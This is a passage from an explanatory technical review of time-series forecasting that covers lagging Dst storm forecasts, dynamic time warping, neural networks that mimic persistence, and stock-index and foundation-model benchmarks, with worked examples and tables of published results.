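Suwandee and Suwanwimolkul also tested how useful generated pictures of the sky are. They trained a separate network to estimate irradiance from real photographs. Its error was 63.5 W/m² when they gave it the true future photographs and 132.2 W/m² when they gave it pictures from their own generator, so most of the difficulty lies in forecasting the sky. The generated pictures were no better than repeating the last photograph, which gave an error of 127.9 W/m². The repeated photograph also scored best of all the forecasts on a measure of visual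 similarity, because it is a real picture of the sky, even though the sky has since moved.

The full model, which generates the sky and the irradiance together, had an error of 104.1 W/m² and a skill of 0.18 on root-mean-square error. SUNSET, a 2019 design that also receives past irradiance, had the best skill in the comparison, 0.23, and reached 0.26 on ramps.

The newer model was more useful for warning that a ramp was likely. It produces ten possible futures for each forecast, and the range meant to contain 90% of outcomes averaged 87 W/m² wide in periods without a ramp and 417 W/m² in periods with one. The correlation between the width and the size of the coming ramp was 0.85. An operator could use this to decide when to keep a generator warm, even without knowing exactly when the cloud will arrive. However, the ranges were too narrow, and during ramps they contained only about 60% of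 outcomes.

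## A geomagnetic storm forecast that arrived hours late

A geomagnetic storm is a disturbance of the Earth's magnetic field that begins when the solar wind, the stream of charged particles from the Sun, transfers energy into the space around the planet. Intense storms can damage satellites, power grids and pipelines, so operators want warning hours ahead. Forecasters usually try to give that warning by predicting the Dst (disturbance storm time) index, an hourly measure of a storm's strength. The index can stay steady for long periods and then change abruptly, and a forecast can track it closely without giving any warning of a storm.

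The Dst index is the average disturbance of the horizontal magnetic field at four stations near the equator, in nanotesla (nT). *Machine learning applications in the heliosphere* (2026) explains that a negative value reflects the ring current, a belt of ions around the Earth that grows during a storm and weakens the field at the ground. Guastavino (2024) classes a storm as moderate when Dst falls below −50 nT, intense below −100 nT and extreme below −250 nT. In the superstorm of May 2024, Dst reached −412 nT, according to *First observations of a geomagnetic superstorm with a sub-L1 monitor* (2024). Dst falls steeply during a storm's main phase, then recovers more slowly.

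### A network with a correlation of 0.98

Laperre, Amaya and Lapenta (2020), in *Dynamic Time Warping as a New Evaluation for Dst Forecast*, trained a neural network on hourly data from January 2001 to December 2016. Its inputs were the last six hours of the solar wind's speed and density, the strength and north–south direction of the magnetic field the wind carries, and Dst itself. The direction matters because storms start when the field points south. The first part of the model, a recurrent network, processed the hours in order and kept a running memory. A second, simpler network used the final memory to forecast Dst for each of the next six hours.

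The test set was every April, August and December, 48 months in all. Laperre and colleagues kept months whole because neighbouring hours are so similar that splitting them randomly between training and test sets would have made the test too easy. The table shows the results on the test months.

| Lead time | Network's correlation | Persistence's correlation | Network's typical error (nT) | Persistence's typical error (nT) |
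|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.980 | 0.974 | 3.73 | 4.75 |
| 2 hours | 0.953 | 0.934 | 5.69 | 6.85 |
| 3 hours | 0.924 | 0.895 | 7.16 | 9.00 |
| 4 hours | 0.899 | 0.860 | 8.17 | 9.91 |
| 5 hours | 0.878 | 0.829 | 8.93 | 10.94 |
| 6 hours | 0.859 | 0.799 | 9.57 | 11.86 |

The typical errors are root-mean-square errors. The network beat persistence at every lead time and scored similarly to or better than two networks that other groups had published.

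Laperre and colleagues found the problem when they plotted three storms from the test set. The one-hour forecast looked almost perfect, but the three-hour and five-hour forecasts began the main phase late. The five-hour forecast started to fall about five hours after the real index did, so an operator would have seen the storm in magnetometer readings first. This is a time shift, in which the forecast curve resembles the observed one but lags behind it, typically by the lead time.

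Two earlier groups had noticed the same shift. Stepanova and Pérez saw it by eye in 2000, in forecasts more than three hours ahead. Wintoft and Wik found it in 2018 by sliding their forecasts in time and checking how the correlation with the observations changed. Laperre and colleagues wanted a measure that would detect the shift over the whole test set.

### Dynamic time warping on six hours of a storm

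They built it from dynamic time warping, the algorithm behind the temporal distortion index that solar forecasters use. The algorithm pairs the points of two series, keeping both in time order, so that the total difference between paired points is as small as possible.

Suppose Dst was 0 for two hours, then 0, −10, −60, −100, −80 and −70 over the next six. A persistence forecast two hours ahead gives 0, 0, 0, −10, −60 and −100 for those six hours. The absolute errors are 0, 10, 60, 90, 20 and 30, which sum to 210.

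Warping searches for a pairing with a smaller total difference. In the table below, each row is a forecast and each column an observation. Each cell contains the absolute difference between the two, followed by a running total. The running total is that difference plus the smallest running total among the neighboring cells above, to the left, and diagonally above-left.

| Forecast | Hour 1: 0 | Hour 2: −10 | Hour 3: −60 | Hour 4: −100 | Hour 5: −80 | Hour 6: −70 |
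|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 1: 0 | 0 / 0 | | | | | |
| Hour 2: 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 / 10 | | | | |
| Hour 3: 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 / 10 | 60 / 70 | | | |
| Hour 4: −10 | | 0 / 0 | 50 / 50 | 90 / 140 | | |
| Hour 5: −60 | | | 0 / 0 | 40 / 40 | 20 / 60 | |
| Hour 6: −100 | | | | 0 / 0 | 20 / 20 | 30 / 50 |

The path must run from the top left cell to the bottom right one, so that the two series begin and end together. Tracing the smallest running totals back from the end gives a path with a total of 50. It pairs the forecasts for hours 1, 2 and 3 with the observation at hour 1, the forecast for hour 4 with the observation at hour 2, the forecast for hour 5 with the observation at hour 3, and the forecast for hour 6 with the observations at hours 4, 5 and 6.

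The warping measure counts the time differences along the path and does not use the differences between the matched values. Of the eight pairs here, four have a shift of two hours, two have a shift of one hour and two have none. The four shorter shifts come from forcing the ends to match, so they hardly matter on a long series.

The empty cells in the table come from a rule that Laperre and colleagues added to the standard algorithm. A forecast may be paired only with the observation for the same hour or an earlier one, up to a maximum shift. Cells in the upper right would pair a forecast with a later observation, which would mean the forecast was early. The rule suits a search for late forecasts, but it prevents the measure from detecting early ones. If a forecast is sometimes early and sometimes late, the measure shows only the lateness. The temporal distortion mix measures earliness and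 lateness separately.

### Time shifts of the copy and the network

The measure worked as expected on the persistence forecast. At a lead time of one hour, 99.7% of the pairs had a shift of one hour, and at a lead time of six hours, 98.1% had a shift of six hours. The table shows the network's results as percentages of all pairs, with the average shift they imply in the last column.

| Lead time | No shift | 1 h | 2 h | 3 h | 4 h | 5 h | 6 h | Average shift (h) |
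|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 35.2 | 57.8 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 hours | 11.5 | 33.4 | 42.8 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 3 hours | 7.4 | 11.3 | 28.7 | 35.5 | 9.0 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| 4 hours | 6.8 | 6.6 | 11.5 | 24.9 | 30.9 | 11.0 | 8.3 | 3.3 |
| 5 hours | 7.3 | 5.4 | 7.3 | 11.7 | 22.5 | 28.0 | 17.8 | 3.9 |
| 6 hours | 7.9 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 7.9 | 11.7 | 21.5 | 39.7 | 4.3 |

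The most common shift equals the lead time at every lead time, as it does when a model copies its input. Laperre and colleagues concluded that the network behaved like persistence and had failed in its purpose, although it had learned something from the solar wind.

The pattern is much weaker than for the copy, though. At a lead time of three hours, 47% of the pairs have a shift shorter than the lead time. Another 17% have a longer one, meaning the forecast lagged more than a copy of the latest value would. Those pairs probably reflect differences in shape between the two curves, because warping treats every mismatch as a shift in time. The average shift is therefore a rough figure, but it suggests that the network was about 15 minutes ahead of a copy at one hour and about an hour and a half ahead at six.

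### Forecasting the hourly change

Laperre and colleagues attributed the delay to Dst's high autocorrelation, which lets a network score well by repeating its input. After they controlled for the values in between, only values one or two hours old still carried much information about the current value.

Laperre and colleagues therefore trained the same network to forecast the change in Dst from each hour to the next, and added past changes to its inputs. The delay pattern largely disappeared from the warping table, although at one hour the most common shift was still one hour (44.9% of pairs, against 42.6% with no shift). The scores also fell sharply. The correlation between forecast and outcome was 0.630 at one hour, 0.393 at two and 0.168 at six, and R² fell from 0.397 at one hour to 0.025 at six. They considered the lower scores an advantage because they no longer gave a false sense of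 accuracy.

Most of this fall in correlation, from 0.980 to 0.630, comes from predicting the next hour's change in Dst instead of Dst itself. At one hour, the new network was more accurate, with an error of 3.22 nT compared with 3.73 nT for the original. Adding the latest Dst value, which is known exactly, turns its forecast of the change into a forecast of Dst with the same error. That forecast has an R² of 0.970, compared with the original network's 0.960.

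This is probably because the new network starts from an exact copy of the latest value, like the learned weather models that add a predicted change to the current map. The original network makes small errors when it reproduces that value.

The R² of a one-hour change forecast is also its skill against persistence. This is because the mean hourly change in Dst is practically zero over the long run, and forecasting zero change is the same as persistence. The change network's skill is about 0.40. Its correlation of 0.630 is a change correlation, the correlation between the change that a forecast predicts from the latest value and the change that then occurs. Computing these two numbers requires no retraining, only subtracting the latest value from both the forecast and the outcome.

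The comparison does not extend to longer lead times. At six hours, the change network predicts the change between the fifth hour and the sixth, which is much harder to predict than the level. Forecasting the level requires adding all six predicted changes to the current level, and small predicted changes in the same direction can add up to a useful forecast. A correlation of 0.168 for the sixth change therefore does not show that the six-hour forecast of the level is useless.

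### A persistence error that was too large

The published persistence error at one hour, 4.745, is too large, which inflates the original network's skill against persistence. Using that error, the skill is 1 − (3.731/4.745)², or 0.38, close to the change network's score and far above the zero that a pure copier would get.

The evidence is the mean error in the same table, the average amount by which each forecast was too high or too low. Persistence one hour ahead has a mean error of 2.18 nT, but a true copy should have a mean error of almost exactly zero over a long series. Each observation is added once as a forecast and subtracted once as an outcome, so everything cancels except the first and last values of each unbroken run. To produce that error over 32,166 test hours, Dst would have had to fall by roughly 1,460 nT in every one of the 48 test months, more than three times the depth of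 the May 2024 storm.

The mean squared error is the squared mean error plus the variance of the errors, so subtracting the squared mean error removes the offset. Laperre and colleagues do not make this correction, but their published figures are enough to calculate it:

| Lead time | Persistence's mean error (nT) | Network's skill, published errors | Network's skill, offset removed |
|---|---|---|---|
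| 1 hour | 2.18 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| 2 hours | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 3 hours | 2.80 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| 4 hours | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| 5 hours | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 6 hours | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Before the correction, the network appears most skilful at a lead time of one hour. After the correction, its skill is lowest at one hour and rises steadily up to six hours.

The change experiment provides a check that doesn't depend on the persistence rows. Its error and R² at one hour imply a root-mean-square hourly change in Dst of 4.14 nT, which is by definition the error of a one-hour copy. The rows for the other five lead times give almost the same figure. Removing the offset from the published 4.75 nT gives 4.22 nT, which is close to 4.14 nT. With 4.14 nT as the reference, the original network's skill at one hour is 0.19, about half that of the change network.

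The cause of the offset is not clear from the published figures. The mean error jumps irregularly from one lead time to the next, so a fault in the calculation is more likely than a trend in the data. The weak reference made the network look more skillful without any change to its forecasts. A persistence forecast has no parameters to tune, but it can still be calculated incorrectly, and checking the mean error is a quick way to catch that.

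The network's remaining advantage at one hour is also fairly uncertain. When Laperre and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten different choices of months, the network's one-hour error varied by about 0.8 nT, more than its 0.4 to 0.5 nT advantage over a correct copy. But stormier months raise the errors of both the network and the copy, so the gap probably varied less.

### How late a good forecast looks

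A time shift is weaker evidence of copying than it looks because, as with the solar forecasts, a good forecast of something hard to predict also lags. If Dst were red noise, the best possible forecast one hour ahead would be damped persistence, and the warping measure would give a shift of one hour almost everywhere, as it does for a copy.

The network's forecasts had more skill than that, but not enough to show the storms much earlier. The identity that splits a copier's squared error into two parts implies that a best estimate with a skill of 0.2 predicts changes about 45% as large as the real ones. Most of a sudden fall would then appear in the forecast only after it had happened.

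The delay also has a physical cause. The spacecraft that measure the solar wind are near L1, a point between the Earth and the Sun, and the wind takes roughly an hour to travel from there to the Earth, according to *Geomagnetic storm forecasting service StormFocus* (2018). A forecast five hours ahead is therefore made without measurements of the wind that will arrive in the fourth and fifth hours. If that wind starts the storm, the forecast can rely only on the solar wind's recent history and the current state of the ring current.

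The original network had not reached this limit one hour ahead. Its squared error was about 20% lower than the persistence forecast's, while the change network's was about 40% lower with essentially the same information. So some of the original network's delay came from its training, and the rest from storms that could not be predicted from those data.

### Attempts to remove the delay

Cristoforetti, Battiston and colleagues (2022), in *Prominence of the training data preparation in geomagnetic storm prediction*, trained a similar network on data from 1990 to 2008, tested it on later years and found the same time shifts with the warping measure. Relative to persistence, it performed about as well as the network of Laperre and colleagues. Both have a skill of 0.35 at six hours, and their skills differ by no more than 0.02 from two to five hours. Cristoforetti and colleagues concluded that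 their network was better, with a six-hour error of 8.7 nT against 9.6, but persistence also had a smaller error in their test years, 10.8 nT against 11.9.

Cristoforetti and colleagues then changed the training so that the network saw storm hours about as often as quiet ones. The share of pairs with a shift equal to the lead time fell from 37% to 21% at one hour and from 27% to 17% at six, which they took as a sign of less persistence. At one hour, however, the average shift rose from 1.1 to 1.9 hours, and the error rose from 3.8 to 6.0 nT, well above the copy's 4.0 nT. The shifts had moved away from the lead time because the forecast fitted the observations less well. At six hours, the average shift fell from 3.8 to 3.1 hours.

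Reweighting did help in intense storms, as these typical errors (in nT) for hours with Dst below −100 nT show:

| Lead time | Persistence | Ordinary training | Reweighted training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 17.0 | 18.2 | 23.6 |
| 3 hours | 43.2 | 40.0 | 35.0 |
| 6 hours | 73.2 | 63.5 | 50.4 |
| 12 hours | 103.4 | 90.4 | 73.8 |

Copying beat both networks one hour ahead in the storms that matter most. The gains at longer lead times come partly from scoring only storm hours, which leaves out false alarms. In quiet hours, with Dst above −20 nT, the reweighted network's twelve-hour error was 15.9 nT, against 9.4 nT for persistence. A better test in the same paper uses only forecasts for which Dst had stayed above −20 nT throughout the twelve hours of input. Persistence never forecasts a storm in these cases, so a network that catches one must have anticipated it. The reweighted network caught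 some of these storms six and twelve hours ahead.

Laperre and colleagues had also suggested leaving past values of the index out of the inputs. Bernoux, Brunet and colleagues (2021), in *An operational approach to forecast the Earth's radiation belts dynamics*, did this with a different index, Ca, a running average of magnetic activity that tracks how full the radiation belts are. Older activity counts for less in the average, with a time constant of four days. Their network received 30 days of solar wind measurements and no past values of Ca, so it could not copy the latest one.

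The network's forecasts still ran late. The temporal distortion mix, which is 1 for a forecast that is always late, rose from 0.13 at three hours ahead to 0.60 at 24 hours, while the correlation remained at 0.89. The delay was worst at the start of a disturbance. Ca rose above an alert threshold 42 times in the test years. The network forecast slightly less than 80% of these rises one hour ahead, more than half up to five hours ahead, and less than a quarter 15 hours ahead. Removing the index from the inputs does not prevent persistence-like behaviour, because a network can estimate the current index from the solar wind and carry the estimate forward.

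Bernoux and colleagues did not compare their network with persistence, on the grounds that the network didn't receive past values of the index, Ca. But a satellite operator who has those values can copy the latest one, and at short lead times the copy was probably more accurate than the network. In three hours Ca moves only about 3% of the way towards the current level of activity. For a copy to have the network's error of 2.62 nT, Ca and the level of activity would typically have to differ by about 85 nT, yet activity peaked at 81 nT in one of the paper's two example storms.

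A forecast can also fail by being early. *First observations of a geomagnetic superstorm with a sub-L1 monitor* reports that, for the May 2024 storm, a model using data from a spacecraft closer to the Sun than L1 put the minimum of SYM-H, a one-minute version of Dst, five hours too early. The predicted depth was off by only 39.5 nT, but the typical error over the storm was 171.5 nT. The warping measure could not identify the early timing because it does not allow a forecast to match a later observation. Samara (2021), in *The Dynamic Time Warping as a Means to Assess Solar Wind*, uses warping to measure differences in both time and amplitude, and also scores a forecast relative to an ideal and a non-ideal prediction.

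### Recent forecasts and earlier measurements

Newer models still rely heavily on past values of the index. *Robust forecasting and physical interpretability* describes a one-hour model that clearly beats persistence, with an R² of about 0.96. In moderate storms, its forecasts depend mainly on past Dst and less on the solar wind. *Artificial Intelligence Could Have Predicted All Space Weather Events* (2025) reports that a network accurately forecast the onset and recovery of the May 2024 storm one hour ahead. The network's inputs included the past 24 hours of SYM-H. Copying is hardest to beat at a one-hour lead time, so the claim needs a skill score against persistence, preferably for the hours around the onset.

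Carrying the latest value forward can beat more elaborate methods during a storm. *Stable Multivariate Functional Time Series Prediction for Major Geomagnetic Indices* (2026) introduces a method that summarises the indices by their main patterns of variation, and compares it with a simple regression on recent values. Six hours ahead, the regression's storm-time error was 6 to 12% lower for Dst and three other indices, because it passed on the latest depression directly while the new method smoothed it. At 24 hours, the two methods' errors for Dst were within 2% of each other. The new method's storm-time errors at that horizon for Dst and two similar indices were 19 to 28% lower than those of a recurrent network and of Chronos, a general-purpose forecasting model.

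Zhang and Paxton, in *Storm-time Dst forecast*, think the best current models forecast storms well only a few hours ahead, and present a pattern-recognition method meant to forecast them about four and a half days ahead. Laperre and colleagues proposed improving forecasts with measurements from L5, a point 60 degrees behind the Earth in its orbit. The Sun's rotation sweeps long-lived streams of solar wind past L5 days before they reach the Earth.

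*Prediction of Dst during solar minimum using in situ measurements at L5* (2020) tested the idea with data from STEREO-B, a spacecraft that passed through the L5 region as it drifted away from the Earth. Forecasts from its measurements there beat a persistence model on every metric. They became less accurate as the spacecraft moved further away, and at about 110 degrees they were no better than persistence. The test covered a quiet part of the solar cycle, and an eruption headed for the Earth may never pass L5.

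## Neural networks that repeat the last value of a time series

Neural networks that forecast electricity use, air pollution and exchange rates can also lag behind the observations, as the storm forecasts did. *Time Series Forecasting Models Copy the Past* (Kosma, Nikolentzos and colleagues, 2022) calls this "mimicking" and defines it using two mean squared errors. The first compares the forecast with the true value, and the second, called the shifted error, compares it with the value one step earlier. A model mimics if its shifted error is the smaller of the two, meaning that its forecasts are closer to the latest known value than to the one they should predict. A model that copies the latest value exactly has a shifted error of zero.

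Kosma and colleagues trained three kinds of network to forecast six series one step ahead. The LSTM keeps a running memory of the series, the TCN (temporal convolutional network) applies filters to stretches of past values, and the Transformer weighs all past values against each other. One series was a synthetic sum of sine waves with random noise. The others were monthly sunspot counts, one customer's electricity use, hourly fine-particle pollution (PM2.5) in Beijing, solar power output in Alabama, and an exchange rate. Each cell for a network gives its error, then its shifted error, all in thousandths.

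| Series | Copy's error | LSTM | TCN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 9.759 | 4.742 / 4.778 | 3.784 / 5.650 | 5.422 / 5.128 |
| Sunspots | 6.825 | 5.739 / 3.572 | 6.043 / 3.485 | 12.21 / 11.21 |
| Electricity | 5.063 | 3.594 / 1.490 | 3.582 / 2.220 | 4.299 / 2.659 |
| PM2.5 | 0.489 | 0.421 / 0.080 | 0.506 / 0.120 | 0.560 / 0.180 |
| Solar | 1.803 | 1.358 / 0.463 | 1.489 / 0.397 | 1.802 / 0.391 |
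| Exchange rate | 0.248 | 0.388 / 0.236 | 0.270 / 0.122 | 3.811 / 3.747 |

By this definition, all three networks mimic on all five real series. On the exchange rate, copying beats every network, and the Transformer's error is 15 times that of copying. On PM2.5, the LSTM beats copying by 14%, but its shifted error is only 0.080, so its forecasts stay close to the latest value.

### Why the test also flags honest forecasts

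The PM2.5 result looks odd because the test flags a network that is better than a copy. But for a best estimate, the copier's squared error is the sum of the forecast's own error and the shifted error. If the shifted error is the smaller of the two, the forecast's own error must be more than half of the copier's, so for a best estimate:

mimicking occurs exactly when skill against persistence is below 0.5

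The published figures allow a check. For a best estimate, the first two columns below should be equal.

| Forecast | Error plus shifted error | Copy's error | Skill against persistence | Mimicking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, LSTM | 5.084 | 5.063 | 0.29 | Yes |
| Electricity, TCN | 5.802 | 5.063 | 0.29 | Yes |
| PM2.5, LSTM | 0.501 | 0.489 | 0.14 | Yes |
| PM2.5, TCN | 0.626 | 0.489 | −0.03 | Yes |
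| Synthetic, LSTM | 9.520 | 9.759 | 0.51 | No |
| Synthetic, Transformer | 10.550 | 9.759 | 0.44 | Yes |

The LSTM's figures match within 0.5% on electricity and 3% on PM2.5. Its forecasts moved about as far from the latest value as their accuracy justified, so scaling its predicted changes up or down would hardly have helped. A network with better information might still have beaten it. The TCN's electricity forecasts had the same skill but moved too far from the latest value, and shrinking its predicted changes by about a sixth would have lowered its error slightly. On the synthetic series, the LSTM's skill is just above 0.5, and it narrowly passes the test.

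Even an ideal forecaster fails the test on some series. For red noise with one-step autocorrelation ρ, the ideal forecast is damped persistence, and its skill against persistence is (1 − ρ)/2. This is below 0.5 for every positive ρ, so the test flags the ideal forecast of any such series.

Copying the last value is not the best forecast when a predictable signal has independent measurement noise. Suppose the noise has variance σ² and the signal's mean squared change per step is D. An ideal forecaster predicts the signal exactly, so its mean squared error is σ². A copier repeats the old noise and leaves out the signal's change, so its error is D + 2σ². The ideal forecaster's skill relative to persistence is therefore at least 0.5, however strong the noise.

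Kosma and colleagues found that mimicking increased with the noise in their synthetic data. For the TCN, the error minus the shifted error rose from −0.006 without noise to 0.008 at the highest noise level. Because the noise was independent from step to step, an ideal forecaster would have passed the test at every level, so the result shows a shortcoming of the networks. The test also flags the Transformer on the exchange rate, but that network was inaccurate rather than copying its input. Its forecasts were typically much further from the latest value than the actual next value was.

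### Whether the forecast goes up when the series does

Kosma and colleagues also measured direction accuracy, the share of steps at which the forecast and observed curves moved the same way. They compared each forecast with the previous forecast rather than with the latest observation. The forecast curve of a model that copies the last value moves the way the series moved one step earlier, so the model gets the direction right only when the series moves the same way twice in a row. If the values are independent random numbers, that happens a third of the time.

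This explains how the electricity LSTM could beat copying by 29% on squared error while its direction accuracy was only 27.8%. A second score compares the forecast's direction with the observed direction one step earlier, so a pure copier scores 100%. The LSTM scored 70.2% on electricity and 84.6% on PM2.5. Neither score tests whether the forecast correctly predicts a rise or fall from the latest observation, which is probably what a user wants to know.

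### A training penalty for errors on large changes

To discourage mimicking, Kosma and colleagues first considered rewarding a network for a large shifted error. Subtracting the shifted error from the ordinary one gives a training objective with no lower limit, however, because a network could improve it forever by moving its forecasts towards infinity. They rearranged the expression and squared its terms to make it safe to minimise. With latest value x, outcome y and forecast f, the result is:

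loss = sum of (y − f)² + λ × sum of [(y − x)(y − f)]²

The two terms combine into the squared error (y − f)² multiplied by 1 + λ(y − x)², where y is the outcome, f is the forecast and x is the latest value. The penalty therefore weights each error by the size of the change that occurred, not by how close the forecast is to the latest value. A forecast that stays at x gets the same penalty as one that overshoots y by |y − x|.

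Suppose the latest value is 0, and the next will be 0 with a 90% chance and 1 with a 10% chance. The best forecast under squared error is 0.1, with an expected error of 0.09, while copying the latest value has an expected error of 0.10. With λ = 10, an outcome of 1 counts eleven times as much as an outcome of 0. The best forecast under this weighted error is 0.55, which has an expected ordinary squared error of 0.29. If a rise and a fall of equal size are equally likely, they get the same weight, and the latest value remains the best forecast.

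Kosma and colleagues report that the penalty raised direction accuracy by 3.33 percentage points on average, while squared error increased "slightly". Their LSTM figures show a much larger increase in squared error on some series.

| Series | Copy's error | LSTM's error, ordinary | LSTM's error, penalised | Direction accuracy, ordinary | Direction accuracy, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 9.759 | 4.742 | 5.747 | 61.6% | 65.7% |
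| Sunspots | 6.825 | 5.739 | 8.857 | 38.8% | 44.0% |
| Electricity | 5.063 | 3.594 | 28.97 | 27.8% | 44.0% |
| PM2.5 | 0.489 | 0.421 | 1.605 | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| Solar | 1.803 | 1.358 | 3.638 | 26.2% | 25.7% |
| Exchange rate | 0.248 | 0.388 | 0.524 | 42.7% | 43.6% |

Ordinary training beat copying the last value on four of the five real series, while penalised training beat it on none. Penalised training improved direction accuracy most on electricity, but the LSTM's direction accuracy there stayed below 50% and its squared error increased eightfold.

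The penalty did little harm when the networks forecast electricity use five steps ahead. Three of the four designs had a slightly lower squared error with it, and direction accuracy rose by 0.3 to 1.4 points. On high-frequency bids for Tesla shares, the penalty raised the TCN's accuracy from 54.5% to 58.6%, but the comparison does not include a forecast that repeats the last value.

### Delays of several steps and copies of whole blocks

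The shifted error checks for a delay of only one step. Akyol, Preist and Schien (2026), in *Investigating Temporal Delays in Time-Series Forecasts*, found that forecasts of electricity and gas consumption can trail by two steps or more, depending on the data's correlations and the network's inputs. They propose a test that shifts the forecast by any number of steps. They also found that errors measured relative to persistence are less likely than standard measures to make delayed forecasts look accurate, although they do not detect a delay directly.

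Kosma and colleagues allow for longer delays by adding a penalty term for each of the last several values.

Networks that forecast hundreds of steps at once need a different baseline, because a single repeated value soon becomes a poor one. In *Two Steps Forward and One Behind*, Ughi, Lomurno and Matteucci (2023) repeated the last block of the series, so a forecast of the next 96 steps copies the last 96. They call this "persistence", although it copies a whole block instead of the latest value. By mean absolute error, the Informer, a 2021 Transformer design that had been regarded as the state of the art, lost to the copied block in 11 of 24 tests. Simple networks with one or a few layers beat the Informer in every test.

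The length of the copied block affects how hard this baseline is to beat. For daily temperatures in Milan, copying the last 192 days gave an error of 1.718 in standardised units, while copying the last 720 gave 0.496. A block of 192 days is about half a year, so the copy predicts winter temperatures for summer. A block of 720 days is close to two years, so the seasons line up. The Informer beat the 192-day copy by a wide margin, but almost any model that used the time of year as an input would do the same.

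### Why copying is the best forecast of a random walk

Suppose a price that follows a random walk is 100 today and equally likely to be 99 or 101 tomorrow. Forecasting 100 gives a squared error of 1 either way. Forecasting 100 + a gives an average squared error of 1 + a². The best forecast is therefore the latest price, because predicting any move, up or down, increases the average error.

On a random walk, a network's expected error is the copy's error plus the network's shifted error. If the predicted changes in the exchange-rate forecasts had been unrelated to the real ones, the LSTM's error would have been about 0.484 and the TCN's 0.370. The actual errors, 0.388 and 0.270, were lower than that but higher than the copy's 0.248, so the predicted changes had some relation to the real ones but were too large. Keeping about 41% of each predicted change would, in hindsight, have given the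 TCN a skill of 0.08. The average of the last three values also had a slightly lower error than the copy, 0.244, so the series may not have been an exact random walk.

Share prices should behave much like random walks if traders use public information quickly. If that information showed that today's price was reliably too low, buyers would push it up today, and only news would move it tomorrow. Economists call this the efficient-markets hypothesis. There are persistent exceptions, and researchers disagree about how predictable share indices are. Still, a network that forecasts tomorrow's closing price from public data should be expected to do little better than copying today's, and a large claimed improvement needs explaining.

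### Linear models and 720 networks on the S&P 500

Sitaula and Opitz (2026), in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, tested this on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. They used daily data from January 2006 to July 2025 and kept the last 966 trading days for testing. The inputs were the latest closing price, five economic and market indicators such as unemployment and expected volatility, and three measures of recent price movements. They trained each of 24 network designs 30 times and reported averages over the runs. The RNNs are recurrent networks with a simpler memory than the LSTMs. The table shows the best or most stable design of each kind, with typical errors (root-mean-square) in index points.

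| Forecast of tomorrow's close | Typical error | Skill against persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of today's close | 53.16 | 0 |
| Three-layer RNN | 53.97 | −0.03 |
| Single-layer LSTM | 54.06 | −0.03 |
| Two-layer LSTM | 54.41 | −0.05 |
| Best linear regression | 54.63 | −0.06 |
| Single-layer RNN | 56.27 | −0.12 |

None of the 24 designs or the five linear regressions beat copying the last value on average. The correlation between forecast and outcome was at least 0.996 for every model and 0.9973 for the copy. These correlations are high mostly because the test is long. Over n steps, a random walk's average variance around its own mean is about n/6 times the variance of one step, so copying has an R² of roughly 1 − 6/n. For 966 days this is 0.994, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.997.

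Sitaula and Opitz then averaged ten RNNs and, separately, ten LSTMs. The averaged RNN had an error of 53.71 and the averaged LSTM 53.90, and neither differed significantly from the copy. The published test statistic for the RNN implies a 95% range for its skill of about −0.06 to 0.015. This rules out the large gains claimed elsewhere but not a small, useful one. A forecast whose correlation with daily returns is 0.05 would have a skill of at most 0.0025, and detecting a gain that small would take a far longer test.

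They identify three practices that can make such networks look much better. Some studies smooth the prices used for scoring as well as those used for training, which they estimate lowers the error by 10 to 20 points. Some leave the copy out of the comparison. Others report the best of many training runs, which lowers the error by another 1 to 3 points. In their own benchmark, every design had a higher average error than the copy, but one of the 180 single-layer RNN runs had an error of 52.99, just below the copy's.

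They estimate that these practices together can turn a true error of about 55 points into a reported 34. Measured against a correct copy, an error of 34 would mean a skill of 0.59. On a series this close to a random walk, a skill that high would more likely come from a flawed test than from a good forecast.

### Flat forecasts from time-series foundation models

A time-series foundation model is a large network trained on many kinds of series so that it can forecast a new one with little or no further training. *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models* reports that such models' forecasts of hourly returns, the relative changes in price, for 1,000 US shares were almost flat near zero and ranked the shares poorly. Forecasts of the change in trading volume for the same shares did not collapse.

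A flat forecast of returns and a copy of the price are the same forecast in different units, since a return of zero means that the price stays where it is. A copy of the latest return is a different forecast, which predicts that the last move will happen again. For unpredictable returns with a variance of 1, the two compare as follows:

| Forecast of the next return | Size of forecasts relative to returns | Squared error | What it implies for the price |
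|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, always zero | 0 | 1 | Stays at its latest value |
| Copy of the latest return | 1 | 2 | Repeats its latest move |

A copying forecast varies about as much as the outcomes but lags behind them, while a flat forecast has little or no variation. Shifting the forecast curve in time can reveal a copy but not a flat forecast. When both forecast the same quantity, they can be distinguished by amplitude, which is the spread of the forecasts divided by the spread of the outcomes. It is near 1 for a copy and near 0 for a flat forecast.

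The study trained a small network on data from 2015 to late 2022 and tested it on later hours. The network used the previous 96 hourly values of one share to forecast the next. The correlation in the table measures how well the forecasts ranked the 1,000 shares within each hour.

| Target and training objective | Amplitude | Correlation across shares |
|---|---|---|
| Returns, squared error | 0.027 | 0.046 |
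| Returns, correlation only | 25.3 | 0.124 |
| Returns, both combined | 1.84 | 0.126 |
| Volume change, squared error | 0.391 | 0.530 |

Most of the flatness is appropriate for a forecast so weakly correlated with the returns. Rescaling a forecast to minimise its squared error makes its amplitude equal to its correlation with the outcome, so a forecast with a correlation of 0.046 should have an amplitude of about 0.05. The network's amplitude of 0.027 was somewhat too small, but even a well-scaled version would look like a straight line on a plot with the returns.

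The low correlation was partly avoidable, however. The same network ranked the shares much better from the same inputs when its training rewarded correlation, so the first version had failed to use information in the data. Training on squared error did not teach the network to rank the shares this well because squared error scores each share separately. In a two-share example from the study, the squared error stays at 1.40 while the average correlation across the shares ranges from 0.03 to 0.37.

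The model trained with the combined objective made forecasts almost twice as spread out as the returns, and its squared error was more than three times that of the flat forecast. The objective suits an investor choosing between shares better than someone who needs to know the size of a move. It also improved the correlation for all twelve other forecasting models in the study.

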